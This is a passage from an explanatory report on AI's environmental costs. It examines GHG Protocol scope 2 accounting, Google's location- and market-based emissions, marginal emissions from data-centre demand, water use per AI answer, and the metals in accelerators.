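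In July 2026, GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board asked its technical working group to develop several market-based reporting methods that reflect these different ideas. GHG Protocol is also working on a report format with separate statements for physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of a company's actions. It advises companies that adopt this format early not to subtract one statement's figures from another's (GHG Protocol, 2026).

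Separate statements would make it harder for a company to claim that a purchase in one country means it has no emissions in another. But if several market-based methods were allowed, and the owner of the data centre in the worked case could choose between reporting zero and 18,000 tonnes, it would have a strong incentive to report zero. Requiring it to publish both figures would remove that choice.

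### When new rules could arrive

Published timetables for the revised scope 2 standard conflict. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), dated 29 July, gives later in 2026 for a second consultation and 2027 for the finished standard. GHG Protocol's development plan of the same date gives the second quarter of 2027 for the consultation draft and the fourth quarter of 2028 for publication. The plan is the better authority, and Argus Media's dates resemble GHG Protocol's older schedule, which put publication in late 2027.

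The delay comes mainly from a partnership with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a rival standard for corporate emissions, ISO 14064-1. The two bodies are merging their standards, and ISO's committees have to vote on the result. The plan doesn't guarantee a second consultation on scope 2 alone. The board will decide in 2027 whether any topics in the plan need another consultation. GHG Protocol had also intended to phase in the hourly rule over several years after publication, so large companies may not have to apply it before the 2030s.

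The Science Based Targets initiative checks companies' emissions targets against climate science and has approved those of more than 10,000 companies. According to Trellis, the initiative's new corporate net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now, so a company can have an approved target without it.

John Powers, formerly of the energy company Schneider Electric, told Trellis that fewer companies had signed agreements for wind and solar power in 2026 because demand from data-centre companies had raised prices and buyers wanted to know the accounting rules before signing.

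### Google's two totals

Alphabet's accounts for 2025 give both results for almost the same electricity, since Google makes up nearly all of the group. Its scope 2 emissions were 15.1 million tonnes of CO2e by location and 2.8 million by market. Ernst & Young found no need for material changes, in a review that involved less checking than a full examination.

| Region | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) |
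|---|---|---|
| North America | 11,669,400 | 783,700 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1,101,800 | 134,800 |
| Latin America | 130,600 | 13,900 |
| Asia Pacific | 2,246,900 | 1,882,600 |
| Total | 15,148,700 | 2,815,000 |

Contracts and certificates cut Google's reported emissions by 93% in North America but by only 16% in Asia Pacific. Asia Pacific therefore accounts for 67% of the market-based total, compared with 15% of the location-based total. A manager who used only the market-based figures would look for savings mainly in Asia, where Google has found clean power hard to buy, even though most of the emissions from the grids it uses occur in North America.

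In the same year, Alphabet reported that it had procured renewable electricity equal to 100% of its consumption. It could still report 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions because the percentage is a worldwide annual total, so a surplus of wind power in one region can make up for a shortage in another. Market-based accounting doesn't allow this, since certificates have to come from the same market as the consumption. The percentage also counts renewable electricity already in the local grids.

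Google also measures the share of its electricity that it matches with carbon-free generation on the same grid in the same hour, which is a stricter test than the one behind the claim of 100%. This share was 13% in Asia Pacific in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). A photograph caption in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, at 86% clean electricity.

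In 2025, Google began to use certificates that record the hour of generation, according to Trellis. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes the company's work to expand the system. This is some evidence that the proposed rule is feasible for a very large buyer, but not that it is feasible for a small company in a country without hourly data.

In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), announced that the company had reduced its operational emissions (scope 1 plus market-based scope 2) by 2% in 2025 while its electricity demand grew by 37%. She presents this as proof that growth can be separated from the carbon footprint. The location-based figure would have stayed level only if the grids Google uses had become 27% cleaner in one year. That figure almost certainly rose, and Google's contracts kept the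 market-based total down.

Some of those contracts probably add clean power. In 2025, Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new capacity. Brandt compares the electricity these plants will generate to the amount Greece uses. But plants that haven't opened yet can't explain a fall in emissions in 2025.

Critics have accused Google of using market-based accounting to hide its emissions. Computer Weekly quotes Ressel of the Kairos Fellowship, an American campaign group, who said in 2025 that Google claimed a 12% fall in data-centre emissions by "only reporting market-based emissions". The complaint is fair about the headline claim but not about the accounts for 2025, which give both market-based and location-based totals.

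The method also affects which part of the business looks most harmful. Alphabet reports 9.0 million tonnes of emissions for capital goods, mainly servers and buildings, a total that includes a small amount from customers' use of its products. That is three times its market-based emissions from electricity, but about 60% of its location-based ones. By the market-based method, the company should therefore concentrate on how its suppliers make the hardware, even though electricity is still the larger problem by the location-based method.

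### What the companies promised

Google tracks its climate goals with another total, which Brandt calls its "ambition-based" footprint. According to ESG Dive, this total leaves out some food and other purchases that Google considers peripheral or hard to influence. It also includes deductions for certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity and for certificates for aviation fuel. GHG Protocol's current rules don't allow these market-based deductions in scope 3.

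| Alphabet or Google, 2025 | Million tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| All scopes, with location-based scope 2 | 31.2 |
| All scopes, with market-based scope 2 | 18.8 |
| "Ambition-based" footprint | about 14 |

Even the lowest of these totals has risen by roughly three quarters since 2019, according to figures Brandt gives. He writes that the company's measures avoided more than 58 million tonnes in 2025, seven times its ambition-based footprint in 2019, and that without them the 2025 footprint would have been five times as large. These ratios imply that the footprint grew from about 8 million tonnes to about 14 million. The avoided tonnes depend on a hypothetical scenario, but they cancel out when calculating the percentage growth. The 2% fall that Brandt highlights compares 2025 only with the year before and leaves out the supply chain, where emissions rose by 25%.

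The other large cloud and AI companies have followed a similar course. Cruz (2026), in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, calculates from the companies' own data that emissions at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all roughly 60% to 80% higher than around the time of their pledges. Cruz writes for GreenSeal, a company that offers services in energy-efficient software. Because the companies made their pledges at different times, the figures are better evidence that emissions have risen at all four than of which company has done worst.

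Some of the companies' original promises were firmer than others. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in January 2020 that the company "will be carbon negative" by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon than it emitted. Amazon had already co-founded The Climate Pledge, with a target of net zero by 2040. Facebook, now Meta, set a goal of net-zero emissions across its value chain in 2030. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2020 that the company was "aiming" to run on carbon-free energy everywhere and at all times by 2030.

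Cruz argues that the companies reworked these pledges to fit the growth of AI. They began calling their goals "moonshots", made comparisons with the previous year instead of a fixed starting year, and stopped claiming to be carbon neutral. Smith's language supports this argument. In May 2024 he told Bloomberg Green that "the moon is five times as far away as it was in 2020".

The evidence against Google is weaker on this point. Brandt now calls its goals "intentionally aspirational" and says the company made this clear from the start. She has some support on carbon-free energy, because Pichai used the word "moonshot" in the original announcement. The goal he set is also much harder to meet than the annual match Google has now reported for nine years in a row. Using carbon-free energy everywhere and at all times would require hourly matching on each local grid, including the Asian grids where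 the carbon-free share is 13%.

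## What extra demand for electricity causes

Location-based and market-based accounting are both forms of attributional accounting, which divides up emissions that power stations have already produced. Consequential accounting estimates how emissions would have differed under a different decision, such as not building a data centre. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025) treats "attributional" and "consequential" as other names for inventory and project accounting, respectively.

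### Which power station responds

When a data centre switches on more servers, most power stations on the grid don't change their output. Wind farms and nuclear plants are usually already producing all they can, so the extra electricity comes from a plant with spare capacity, which often burns gas or coal. That plant's extra emissions are called the short-run marginal emissions, or operating margin. If the demand lasts for years, utilities may also build new plants or keep old ones open. Long-run marginal emissions include the effect of these changes, which the GHG Protocol calls the build margin.

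Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, estimated the short-run emissions from extra demand on PJM, the largest American grid, which serves the data centres of northern Virginia. They ranked 682 fossil-fuel generating units by cost for every hour of 2025, added demand, and worked out which units would supply it. An extra 100 megawatts caused an average of 650 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in January and 690 in July, compared with grid averages of about 350 and 360 in those months.

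Over January, that extra demand would cause 48,250 tonnes of emissions. Location-based accounting would assign 25,780 tonnes to the data centre. The rest would raise the grid average, so other customers would report it. Depending on the month, location-based accounting left out 47% to 59% of the emissions the new demand caused.

The model ignores limits on transmission lines and probably relies too much on coal. In the model, a coal plant responds to extra demand in 45–49% of hours, but PJM's data for Ashburn, Virginia, show emission rates typical of coal in only 21% of five-minute intervals in January and 28% in July. Weighting typical emission rates by PJM's shares gives roughly 500 grams per kilowatt-hour in January and 560 in July, still about one and a half times the grid average.

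Marginal rates can't simply replace averages in company accounts, because the emissions calculated from them don't add up to the grid's total. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, modelled the western United States grid, where the average intensity was 202 grams per kilowatt-hour and the marginal rate was 672. Multiplying every customer's consumption by its marginal rate gave 419 million tonnes, but the power stations emitted only 126 million. To balance the accounts, Cote and Sun had to assign large negative entries to clean generators and transmission lines.

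### A data centre on a hydropower grid

Suppose that a grid generates 9,000 GWh a year from hydropower and 1,000 GWh from gas at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. It emits 400,000 tonnes, an average of 40 grams, which is close to Norway's figure. The dams already use all the water the rivers bring. A new data centre needs 100 GWh a year, and the gas plants supply all of it:

extra emissions = 100 GWh × 400 g per kWh = 40,000 tonnes

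new grid average = 440,000 tonnes ÷ 10,100 GWh = 43.6 g per kWh

data centre's share = 100 GWh × 43.6 g per kWh = 4,360 tonnes

The data centre adds 40,000 tonnes to the grid's emissions but correctly reports only 4,360 tonnes, its share of the grid's total. The grid's other customers report the remaining 35,640 tonnes, although they use no more electricity than before.

Suppose the owner could have built on a grid with an average of 600 grams, where a similar gas plant would also have supplied the extra electricity. Choosing the hydropower grid cuts the reported total from about 60,000 tonnes to 4,360, but building in either place adds 40,000 tonnes of emissions. The 22-fold difference between Poland and Norway for the Brookhaven server is also a difference between averages. Extra demand in Norway could leave less hydropower to export and cause a plant in a neighbouring country to burn more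 fuel.

Gas meets only some of the extra demand on a real hydropower grid. In Cote and Sun's model, marginal emissions in the Pacific Northwest and Montana averaged only about 90 grams, because dams or wind farms could often supply more. Gas plants sometimes met the extra demand in the southern part of the region. If the model is right, the region is an excellent place for a data centre.

But the 90-gram figure is probably too low. The model calculates each hour separately, and its dams generate 268,392 GWh a year, about 81% of what their turbines could produce running non-stop. Real rivers seldom supply enough water for that. A dam that releases more water in the afternoon may have less at night, when a gas plant has to make up the difference. A low average is therefore a good reason to choose a site only if the grid regularly has clean power that it can't otherwise use or store.

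### Moving computing to cleaner places and hours

Some computing can wait a few hours or run in another city, and Google already shifts flexible work to hours with a lower carbon intensity. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), an early study of delaying work in this way, used average intensity because the marginal data were too uncertain, and noted that Google's system also used the average. Marginal data are uncertain because nobody can directly observe which plant would have responded to a change in demand. But average intensity may still be the wrong measure for deciding when or where to run flexible work, even though it can be calculated precisely.

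Shi and Yan cite a comparison on a test grid in which shifting work according to average carbon intensity left total emissions almost unchanged or slightly higher, and moved about 1% of the accounted emissions to other customers. Only shifting according to marginal emissions reduced the total.

Cote and Sun tested marginal shifting with eight simulated data centres of 100 megawatts each, which could move up to 20% of their load within a day. They predicted the savings from the marginal rates, then ran the grid model again with the work moved. The reduction in the second run was 92% of the prediction. In three other tests, with larger data centres or only the three in California, it was 86–89%. The eight sites saved 3.3 times as much as the three in California, with 2.7 times the capacity, because marginal rates differ more across the West than within California.

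When work was moved among the same eight data centres to cut electricity costs instead, total emissions rose. Work shifted from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, probably because coal power there was cheaper than gas power elsewhere.

Marginal rates become less reliable as the extra demand grows. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, the next plant in Shi and Yan's ranking was a coal unit emitting 960 grams per kilowatt-hour. It could supply only 47.5 of an extra 100 megawatts, and a gas unit at 400 grams would have supplied the rest. The true rate for the whole increase was 660 grams, so the marginal rate overstated it by 45%. For an increase of 1,000 megawatts, the marginal rate was wrong by more than 10% in most hours of every month except July. *Using Geographic Load Shifting to Reduce Carbon Emissions* (2022) also found that small shifts in load work well but larger ones tend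 to save less.

Cote and Sun's results look better partly because they add up many cases. They placed a 200-megawatt load at a random location and hour 1,000 times, and the total increase in emissions was 114% of the prediction. Shi and Yan point out that overestimates in some hours cancel underestimates in others, which doesn't help an operator deciding what to do in a particular hour. PJM publishes a new marginal rate every five minutes, but the type of plant it indicates changed from one interval to the next more than half the time, so an operator starting an hour-long job would need a forecast.

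All these tests used simulated grids. They support shifting modest amounts of work according to marginal forecasts, but give little support to the common advice to follow the grid average.

### Plants built and plants kept open

A data centre stays in use for many years, so its short-run emissions are only part of its effect. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) points out that studies based on brief changes in demand measure how existing power plants respond but miss the construction of new ones.

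*Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) uses a planning model to show how large the second effect can be. Adding data centres to the model grid changed the cheapest plan from a new transmission line costing $85 million to a 400-megawatt gas plant costing $368 million, with no new line. On another grid, the cheapest addition might be a wind farm.

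Suppose the utility on the hydropower grid responds to the data centre by building a wind farm that supplies the data centre's 100 GWh a year from the sixth year. Over 20 years the data centre causes 200,000 tonnes of emissions, all in the first five. If the utility builds nothing and keeps burning gas, the total is 800,000 tonnes. It is also 800,000 if the utility would have built the wind farm anyway, because without the data centre the wind power would have replaced gas. The wind farm therefore cuts the data centre's effect by three quarters, but only if the utility builds it because of the data centre.

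Analysts often combine the short-run and long-run rates, using weights set largely by convention. GHG Protocol gives the example of a solar array that at first reduces output from a gas plant, which emits about 363 grams per kilowatt-hour, and later leads to the closure of a coal plant, which emits about 907. A United Nations method gives the long-run effect of solar power a weight of 25%, which makes the combined rate 499 grams. A proposed default of 50% would make it 635.

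### Counting the emissions a purchase avoids

In 2025, a group of electricity specialists within GHG Protocol proposed including marginal emissions in company reports. The plan was before GHG Protocol's standards board in May (GHG Protocol, 2025). A company would calculate the emissions its electricity use caused and subtract those its clean-power projects avoided. To count a project, the company would have to show additionality, meaning that the project would not have happened without the company's support.

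If the owner of the data centre on the hydropower grid pays for a solar farm that replaces 100 GWh of coal power emitting 900 grams of CO2 per kWh, the solar farm avoids 90,000 tonnes. The data centre causes 40,000 tonnes, so the net impact is minus 50,000 tonnes. If the solar farm is on a sunny grid where it mainly displaces power from other solar farms, it avoids almost nothing, and the net impact stays near 40,000 tonnes. The current market-based method could give zero in both cases.

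This difference is the main reason to support the proposal. The Emissions First Partnership, a coalition that includes Amazon and Meta, argues that accounts should count emissions by time and place instead of matching megawatt-hours. WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* makes a similar case. ACORE (2026), an American renewable-energy industry group, supports adding the method to market-based accounting but not replacing it. Some respondents to GHG Protocol also pointed to batteries, which an attributional account can show only as a net increase in emissions, even when they help a grid use more clean power.

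Several of these supporters have a commercial interest. WattTime produces marginal emissions data, and large technology companies want credit for their purchases. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech’s bid to rewrite the rules* (2024) reports that companies including Amazon, Meta and Google have funded and lobbied GHG Protocol. It contrasts 3.9 million tonnes of emissions from Meta's electricity use in 2022 with the 273 net tonnes in the company's report. The gap helps explain why these companies care about the choice of method, but it doesn't make their argument about time and place wrong.

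McDonnell (2025) reports in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* that Amazon and Meta opposed tighter limits on market-based claims, while Google supported them. Under a separate metric for avoided emissions, a company with a higher scope 2 figure could still take public credit for distant projects it helped finance.

GHG Protocol's board moved the proposal out of scope 2 and into its work on reporting the effects of actions in all industries. GHG Protocol argues that mixing the two kinds of accounting would make inventories less comparable. Cote and Sun's totals support this, since marginal figures for every customer added up to more than three times the grid's emissions. But the formula the board put out for consultation covered only avoided emissions, not those from consumption. WattTime complains that the board released only part of the plan. The complaint is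 fair, because a company using that formula could report the emissions its solar farm avoids and omit those its data centre causes.

The consultation ran alongside the one on hourly matching. According to GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), 84 of the 133 respondents who answered a question about the formula (63%) considered it inappropriate. Many objected to the amount of hourly data it would need, but others objected that it left out induced emissions, so opposing the formula did not necessarily mean rejecting consequential accounting.

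A more basic objection is that avoided emissions depend on what would have happened without the purchase, which nobody can observe. The solar farm in the example avoids 90,000 tonnes only if it would not otherwise exist. If its developer would have found another buyer, the company avoided nothing and its net impact is 40,000 tonnes instead of minus 50,000, even though the electricity meters would give the same readings.

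GHG Protocol's consultation lists nine tests of additionality. An auditor can check fairly easily whether the law already required the project, or whether the buyer committed before the developer decided to build. But a project that passes both tests might still have gone ahead anyway. A financial test, which checks whether the contract made an unprofitable project worthwhile, is more direct. Because it relies on forecasts and confidential accounts, only 45% of respondents thought it feasible. *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting*, from the American environmental group NRDC, calls the companies' approach offsetting and warns of loopholes.

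Supporters of counting avoided emissions can reply that estimates of induced emissions also depend on what would otherwise have happened, which no one can observe, and that declining to estimate an effect doesn't make it zero. CRS (2026), a non-profit that certifies clean-power purchases, distinguishes the emissions that a plant avoids across the grid from a claim to have gone beyond business as usual. Engineers can estimate reasonably well what a working solar farm displaces, but it is much harder to establish what the buyer's money changed. Estimates of avoided emissions are therefore useful for choosing between projects, but too uncertain to subtract from a company's footprint.

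### What new demand has caused so far

The clearest physical effect of the extra demand is gas generation at data centres. According to the IEA, slow grid connections have led American developers to plan their own gas plants, and about a fifth of these projects have started land clearing or construction. The agency expects around 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

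A site without a grid connection has to build more generating capacity than it normally needs, and the IEA puts the excess at 30% to 70%. With a 70% excess, 15 gigawatts of capacity could serve about 9 gigawatts of steady demand, and with a 30% excess, 27 gigawatts could serve about 21. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the plants would emit roughly 31 to 73 million tonnes a year.

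When a data centre has its own gas plant, it is easy to identify where its electricity comes from, but less obvious whether on-site gas is worse than a grid connection. Shi and Yan give medians of 380 grams for efficient combined-cycle gas units and 570 for simpler gas turbines, both below the 650 to 690 grams they estimate for extra demand on PJM. An on-site plant could therefore cause lower emissions at first, but it also gives the owner a reason to keep burning gas after the grid has become cleaner.

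Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* attributes these orders to data centres, but the figure covers all gas turbine orders, so it doesn't show how many of them data centres caused.

The evidence that data centres delay plant closures is weaker. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes how sustained growth in demand can affect when generators retire, but this doesn't show that data centres kept a particular plant open. To show that, an analyst would need evidence that the owner had firm plans to close the plant and changed them because of data centres. Such a delay would matter because a 500-megawatt coal plant that runs at half its capacity for one extra year, at 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, emits about 2 million tonnes.

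New demand has also brought clean-power contracts. WattTime's *Case study* (2025) credits Meta with more than 15 gigawatts of long-term commitments since 2020. McDonnell cites an association of large buyers that attributes 41% of the renewable energy added to the American grid in the past decade to such contracts. The association has an interest in claiming that the contracts caused these additions, and some of the projects would probably have found other customers.

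Renewables and gas will probably both supply the extra electricity for data centres. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* cites an IEA projection in which renewables provide about 45% of it through 2035 and gas generation for data centres rises by 220 to 285 TWh.

### Will AI save more emissions than it causes?

Companies and researchers often argue that AI will offset its own emissions by helping other industries use less energy. This is also a claim about avoided emissions, so it requires a comparison with a world that has less AI, where people would have used ordinary software and engineering instead.

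The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if people overcome the barriers to adoption. In energy-intensive industries, better control of production could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. AI can also detect faults on power grids and help existing lines carry more electricity. The agency projects that emissions from all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035.

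If all the energy saved came from natural gas, at the standard 56 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, saving 13 exajoules would avoid about 730 million tonnes of emissions. That is twice the projected emissions of data centres, so AI could offset those emissions if users achieved just under half of the potential savings. The threshold would be lower if some of the energy saved came from coal or oil. There is therefore a strong case that AI could avoid more emissions than it causes, because the rest of the economy uses so much energy that a small improvement there can outweigh a large increase in computing.

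Data centres are already using electricity, while any savings from AI depend on changes that many energy companies have not made. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to adopting AI. Fragmented data and concerns about privacy and security also hold them back. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and policies that promote the use of AI cover less than half of energy demand.

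The estimate of 13 exajoules also leaves out the energy demand that AI could add by raising economic growth. The IEA calculates separately that this effect could increase global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel most or all of a 3% saving even before any rebound from cheaper energy services. The two percentages may have slightly different bases, but they are close enough in size that quoting only the saving would be misleading.

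The savings and the new demand may also come from different kinds of AI. A factory can probably improve its controls with a small specialised model, without the large language models that account for much of the new demand. If so, the savings are a good reason to install that model, but they don't offset the emissions from a video generator that played no part in them. A company that claims such an offset should show how much energy its own system saved compared with the best alternative the customer would have used.

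## Water, minerals and discarded hardware

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so accountants can add up emissions from different places. Totals for water use are less informative, because a litre matters far more where water is scarce. One wet season can refill a reservoir, but some aquifers, the layers of rock that hold groundwater, take centuries to recover. Ore deposits do not recover after mining, though people can recycle the metal.

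A carbon figure can miss most of the environmental damage. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that making the hardware accounted for 20% of the carbon footprint of training GPT-4, but for close to 100% of the metal depletion. Cleaner electricity would have lowered the carbon footprint but barely changed the metal depletion.

Cutting carbon emissions can increase water and land use. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, calculate that replacing coal with bioenergy (burning crops, wood or waste) cuts carbon by 72% on average but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100. In Brazil, where dams supply most of the electricity, the carbon footprint per kilowatt-hour is 77% below the world average, but the water and land footprints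 are nearly three times the average.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Water withdrawal is the amount a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Water consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Google's data centres consume about 80% of what they withdraw, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Power stations consume a much smaller share. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives American averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

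Confusing water withdrawal with water consumption can change a total by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues use for consumption unless they say otherwise. A reader who follows their definition would take consumption to be 11 times the projected amount.

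AI uses water in three places, one of which is the data centre. Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips without consuming water, and the building then releases that heat outdoors. Many buildings do this with a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and the rest goes round again. After three to ten rounds, the operator drains the remaining water, because minerals have built up in it, and adds fresh water. A "closed loop" at the chip therefore doesn't guarantee low water use, since the same building may have a cooling tower.

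Power stations also use water, mainly for their own cooling. Accountants usually count extra evaporation from the reservoirs behind dams as well.

Chip factories need ultrapure water to make wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips. Their waste water can contain toxic chemicals. Li and colleagues cite average water recycling rates of 45% at wafer plants and 23% at semiconductor plants in Singapore. They found too little data to include chip making in their estimate of GPT-3's water use.

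### Two estimates of the water behind an answer

The claim that GPT-3 uses half a litre of water for 10 to 50 answers comes from Li and colleagues. They counted water at the data centre and at power stations:

water (litres) = server energy (kWh) × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × power-station litres per kWh)

One estimate for an average Microsoft data centre in the United States is 16.9 millilitres of water per answer. It assumes that each answer uses 4 Wh, that the data centre has a PUE of 1.17, and that each kilowatt-hour consumes 0.55 litres of water on site and 3.142 litres at the power station. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for the median Gemini prompt covers only water consumed on site, so the table adds power-station water to it at the same American average.

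| | GPT-3 answer (Li and colleagues) | Median Gemini prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Server energy (Wh) | 4 | 0.22 |
| On-site water per kWh (litres) | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| On-site water (millilitres) | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Power-station water (millilitres) | 14.7 | 0.75 |
| Total (millilitres) | 16.9 | 1.0 |

Published estimates of the water used per answer are 65 times as high for GPT-3 as for Google's model. Part of the gap comes from counting the water used by power stations, since leaving it out lowers the GPT-3 figure by a factor of 7.7. The GPT-3 estimate also assumes 18 times as much energy per answer. The gap is narrowed because Google's data centres consume about twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as the Microsoft ones assumed for GPT-3.

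Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt as orders of magnitude below an earlier estimate of 50 millilitres, the top of the range for GPT-3. That comparison is unfair because most of the 50 millilitres is water used by power stations, which Google's figure leaves out. Including it raises Google's figure to about 1 millilitre. The rest of the gap comes mostly from different energy figures, and Google's is better supported. Google measured its own machines, whereas the GPT-3 figure of 4 Wh per page comes from a rough statement by the model's developers that generating 100 pages took about 0.4 kWh.

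Water use also depends on location. By the same method, a GPT-3 answer uses 7.1 millilitres in Ireland and 47.5 in Washington state, where dams generate much of the electricity.

### Cooling with water or with electricity

Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity. An operator can avoid evaporation by using dry coolers, in which fans blow air over sealed pipes, but these generally need more electricity.

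Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh of electricity a year for computing. With evaporative cooling, its PUE and water use match those Li and colleagues list for Microsoft's sites in each state. Suppose also that closed, dry cooling eliminates on-site water use but adds 12 GWh of electricity a year.

| | Arizona, evaporative | Arizona, closed | Washington, evaporative | Washington, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
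| Electricity (GWh) | 118 | 130 | 115 | 127 |
| On-site water (million litres) | 163 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Power-station water (million litres) | 585 | 645 | 1,093 | 1,207 |
| Total water (million litres) | 748 | 645 | 1,188 | 1,207 |

In Arizona, closed cooling saves 103 million litres of water overall. Generating the extra electricity it needs would emit about 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at the marginal rate of 672 grams per kilowatt-hour that Cote and Sun calculated for the western grid. In Washington, closed cooling causes the same extra emissions and appears to waste water as well.

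The result for Washington arises partly because average water intensity, like average carbon intensity, can misstate the effect of extra demand. A reservoir loses about the same amount of water to evaporation whether or not a data centre switches on more fans, and a gas plant may supply the additional power. The extra 19 million litres in the table may therefore never evaporate.

Evaporative cooling saves water at distant power stations, but that does little to help a city with a failing reservoir. Closed cooling is the better choice in dry places, and evaporative cooling is easier to defend where water is plentiful and the grid burns a lot of coal or gas. Google says that new data centres in areas of high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation.

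Scheduling work for low-carbon hours can increase water use. Solar power is most abundant around midday, but cooling towers evaporate more water in hot weather. In Virginia, Li and colleagues compared the carbon and water intensity of electricity over five days in April 2022 and found almost no correlation (0.06), so an operator who moves work to low-carbon hours can't assume that this also saves water.

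### Where water is scarce

Some researchers weight each litre by how scarce water is where it is drawn. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an estimate that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint. By that measure, the average server there has about nine times the footprint of one elsewhere in the country.

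National totals don't show local disputes over water. Aczel and colleagues report that a Microsoft complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought. Earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed its water use since. The report also mentions a permit for Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, to use up to 5.5 billion litres a year, but the permit doesn't show how much the site actually uses.

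Fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure their water efficiency, according to research cited in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, so many communities can't compare forecast water use with actual use. Chatham House's *AI's environmental footprint is growing in developing and emerging economies* (2026) warns that environmental rules are not keeping pace with data-centre construction and calls for clearer rules on water. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has pressed AI companies to disclose their carbon emissions and their use of water and land, according to The Next Web's *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs*.

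### The United Nations University report

Guterres's appeal drew on the report by Aczel and colleagues, which the university's Institute for Water, Environment and Health published in June 2026. The report multiplies an estimate of electricity use by the world's average carbon, water and land footprints per kilowatt-hour. For 2030, it uses an IEA projection of electricity use by all data centres and assumes that AI accounts for 40% of it.

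| Projection for 2030 | All data centres | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 945 | 378 |
| Carbon (million tonnes of CO2e) | 399 | 158 |
| Water (trillion litres) | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Land (square kilometres) | 14,500 | 5,744 |

The water total implies 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, about three times the American average that Li and colleagues use. A world average is a poor choice here because nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States. The report itself places the country in a group whose electricity has a water footprint 43% to 66% below the world average. If half of the electricity had such a footprint and the other half had the world average, the 2030 total would be 6.2 to 7.3 trillion litres.

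The 9.3 trillion litres also exclude the water that data centres evaporate on site. At about one litre per kilowatt-hour of computing, that would add roughly 0.9 trillion litres. This amount is small worldwide, but on-site cooling is the part that draws directly on a town's supply.

The land total also needs careful interpretation because it combines reservoirs, fuel extraction and power plants. The report gives onshore wind as one reason for a large land footprint, but farmers can still use most of the land between turbines, unlike land flooded for a reservoir.

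Aczel and colleagues compare the 9.3 trillion litres to the minimum domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, assuming 20 litres per person per day, far less than people use in rich countries. The comparison illustrates the volume and doesn't mean that 1.3 billion people would lose their water. Nevertheless, the headline of a UN web page on the report, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), is that AI is threatening natural resources "for billions". AI's own share of the water would cover the minimum needs of about 500 million people.

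The country figures support well the report's main conclusion that low-carbon electricity is not automatically low in water or land use. That conclusion doesn't depend on these totals, which are rough. The water total is probably too high for electricity alone.

### The metals in an accelerator

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on open language models for Portuguese, estimates the amount of hardware material attributable to ten training runs. It takes a published analysis of what an A100 contains, assumes that the chip lasts three years, and assigns each run a share of the materials based on how much computing it used. The ten runs account for 307 grams of copper, 10 of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3.0 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. These are minimum amounts, because they leave out losses in mining and manufacturing.

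*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum in the circuit boards of accelerators. Because weight is a poor measure of scarcity, life cycle assessors adjust the quantity of each metal for its rarity and express the total as an equivalent amount of antimony, a semi-metal that serves as the reference.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, applied this measure to 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released from 2013 to 2024. They added up the impacts of each card's processor, memory and other components. They found that the carbon footprint of making a card had risen, while metal depletion had stayed roughly level.

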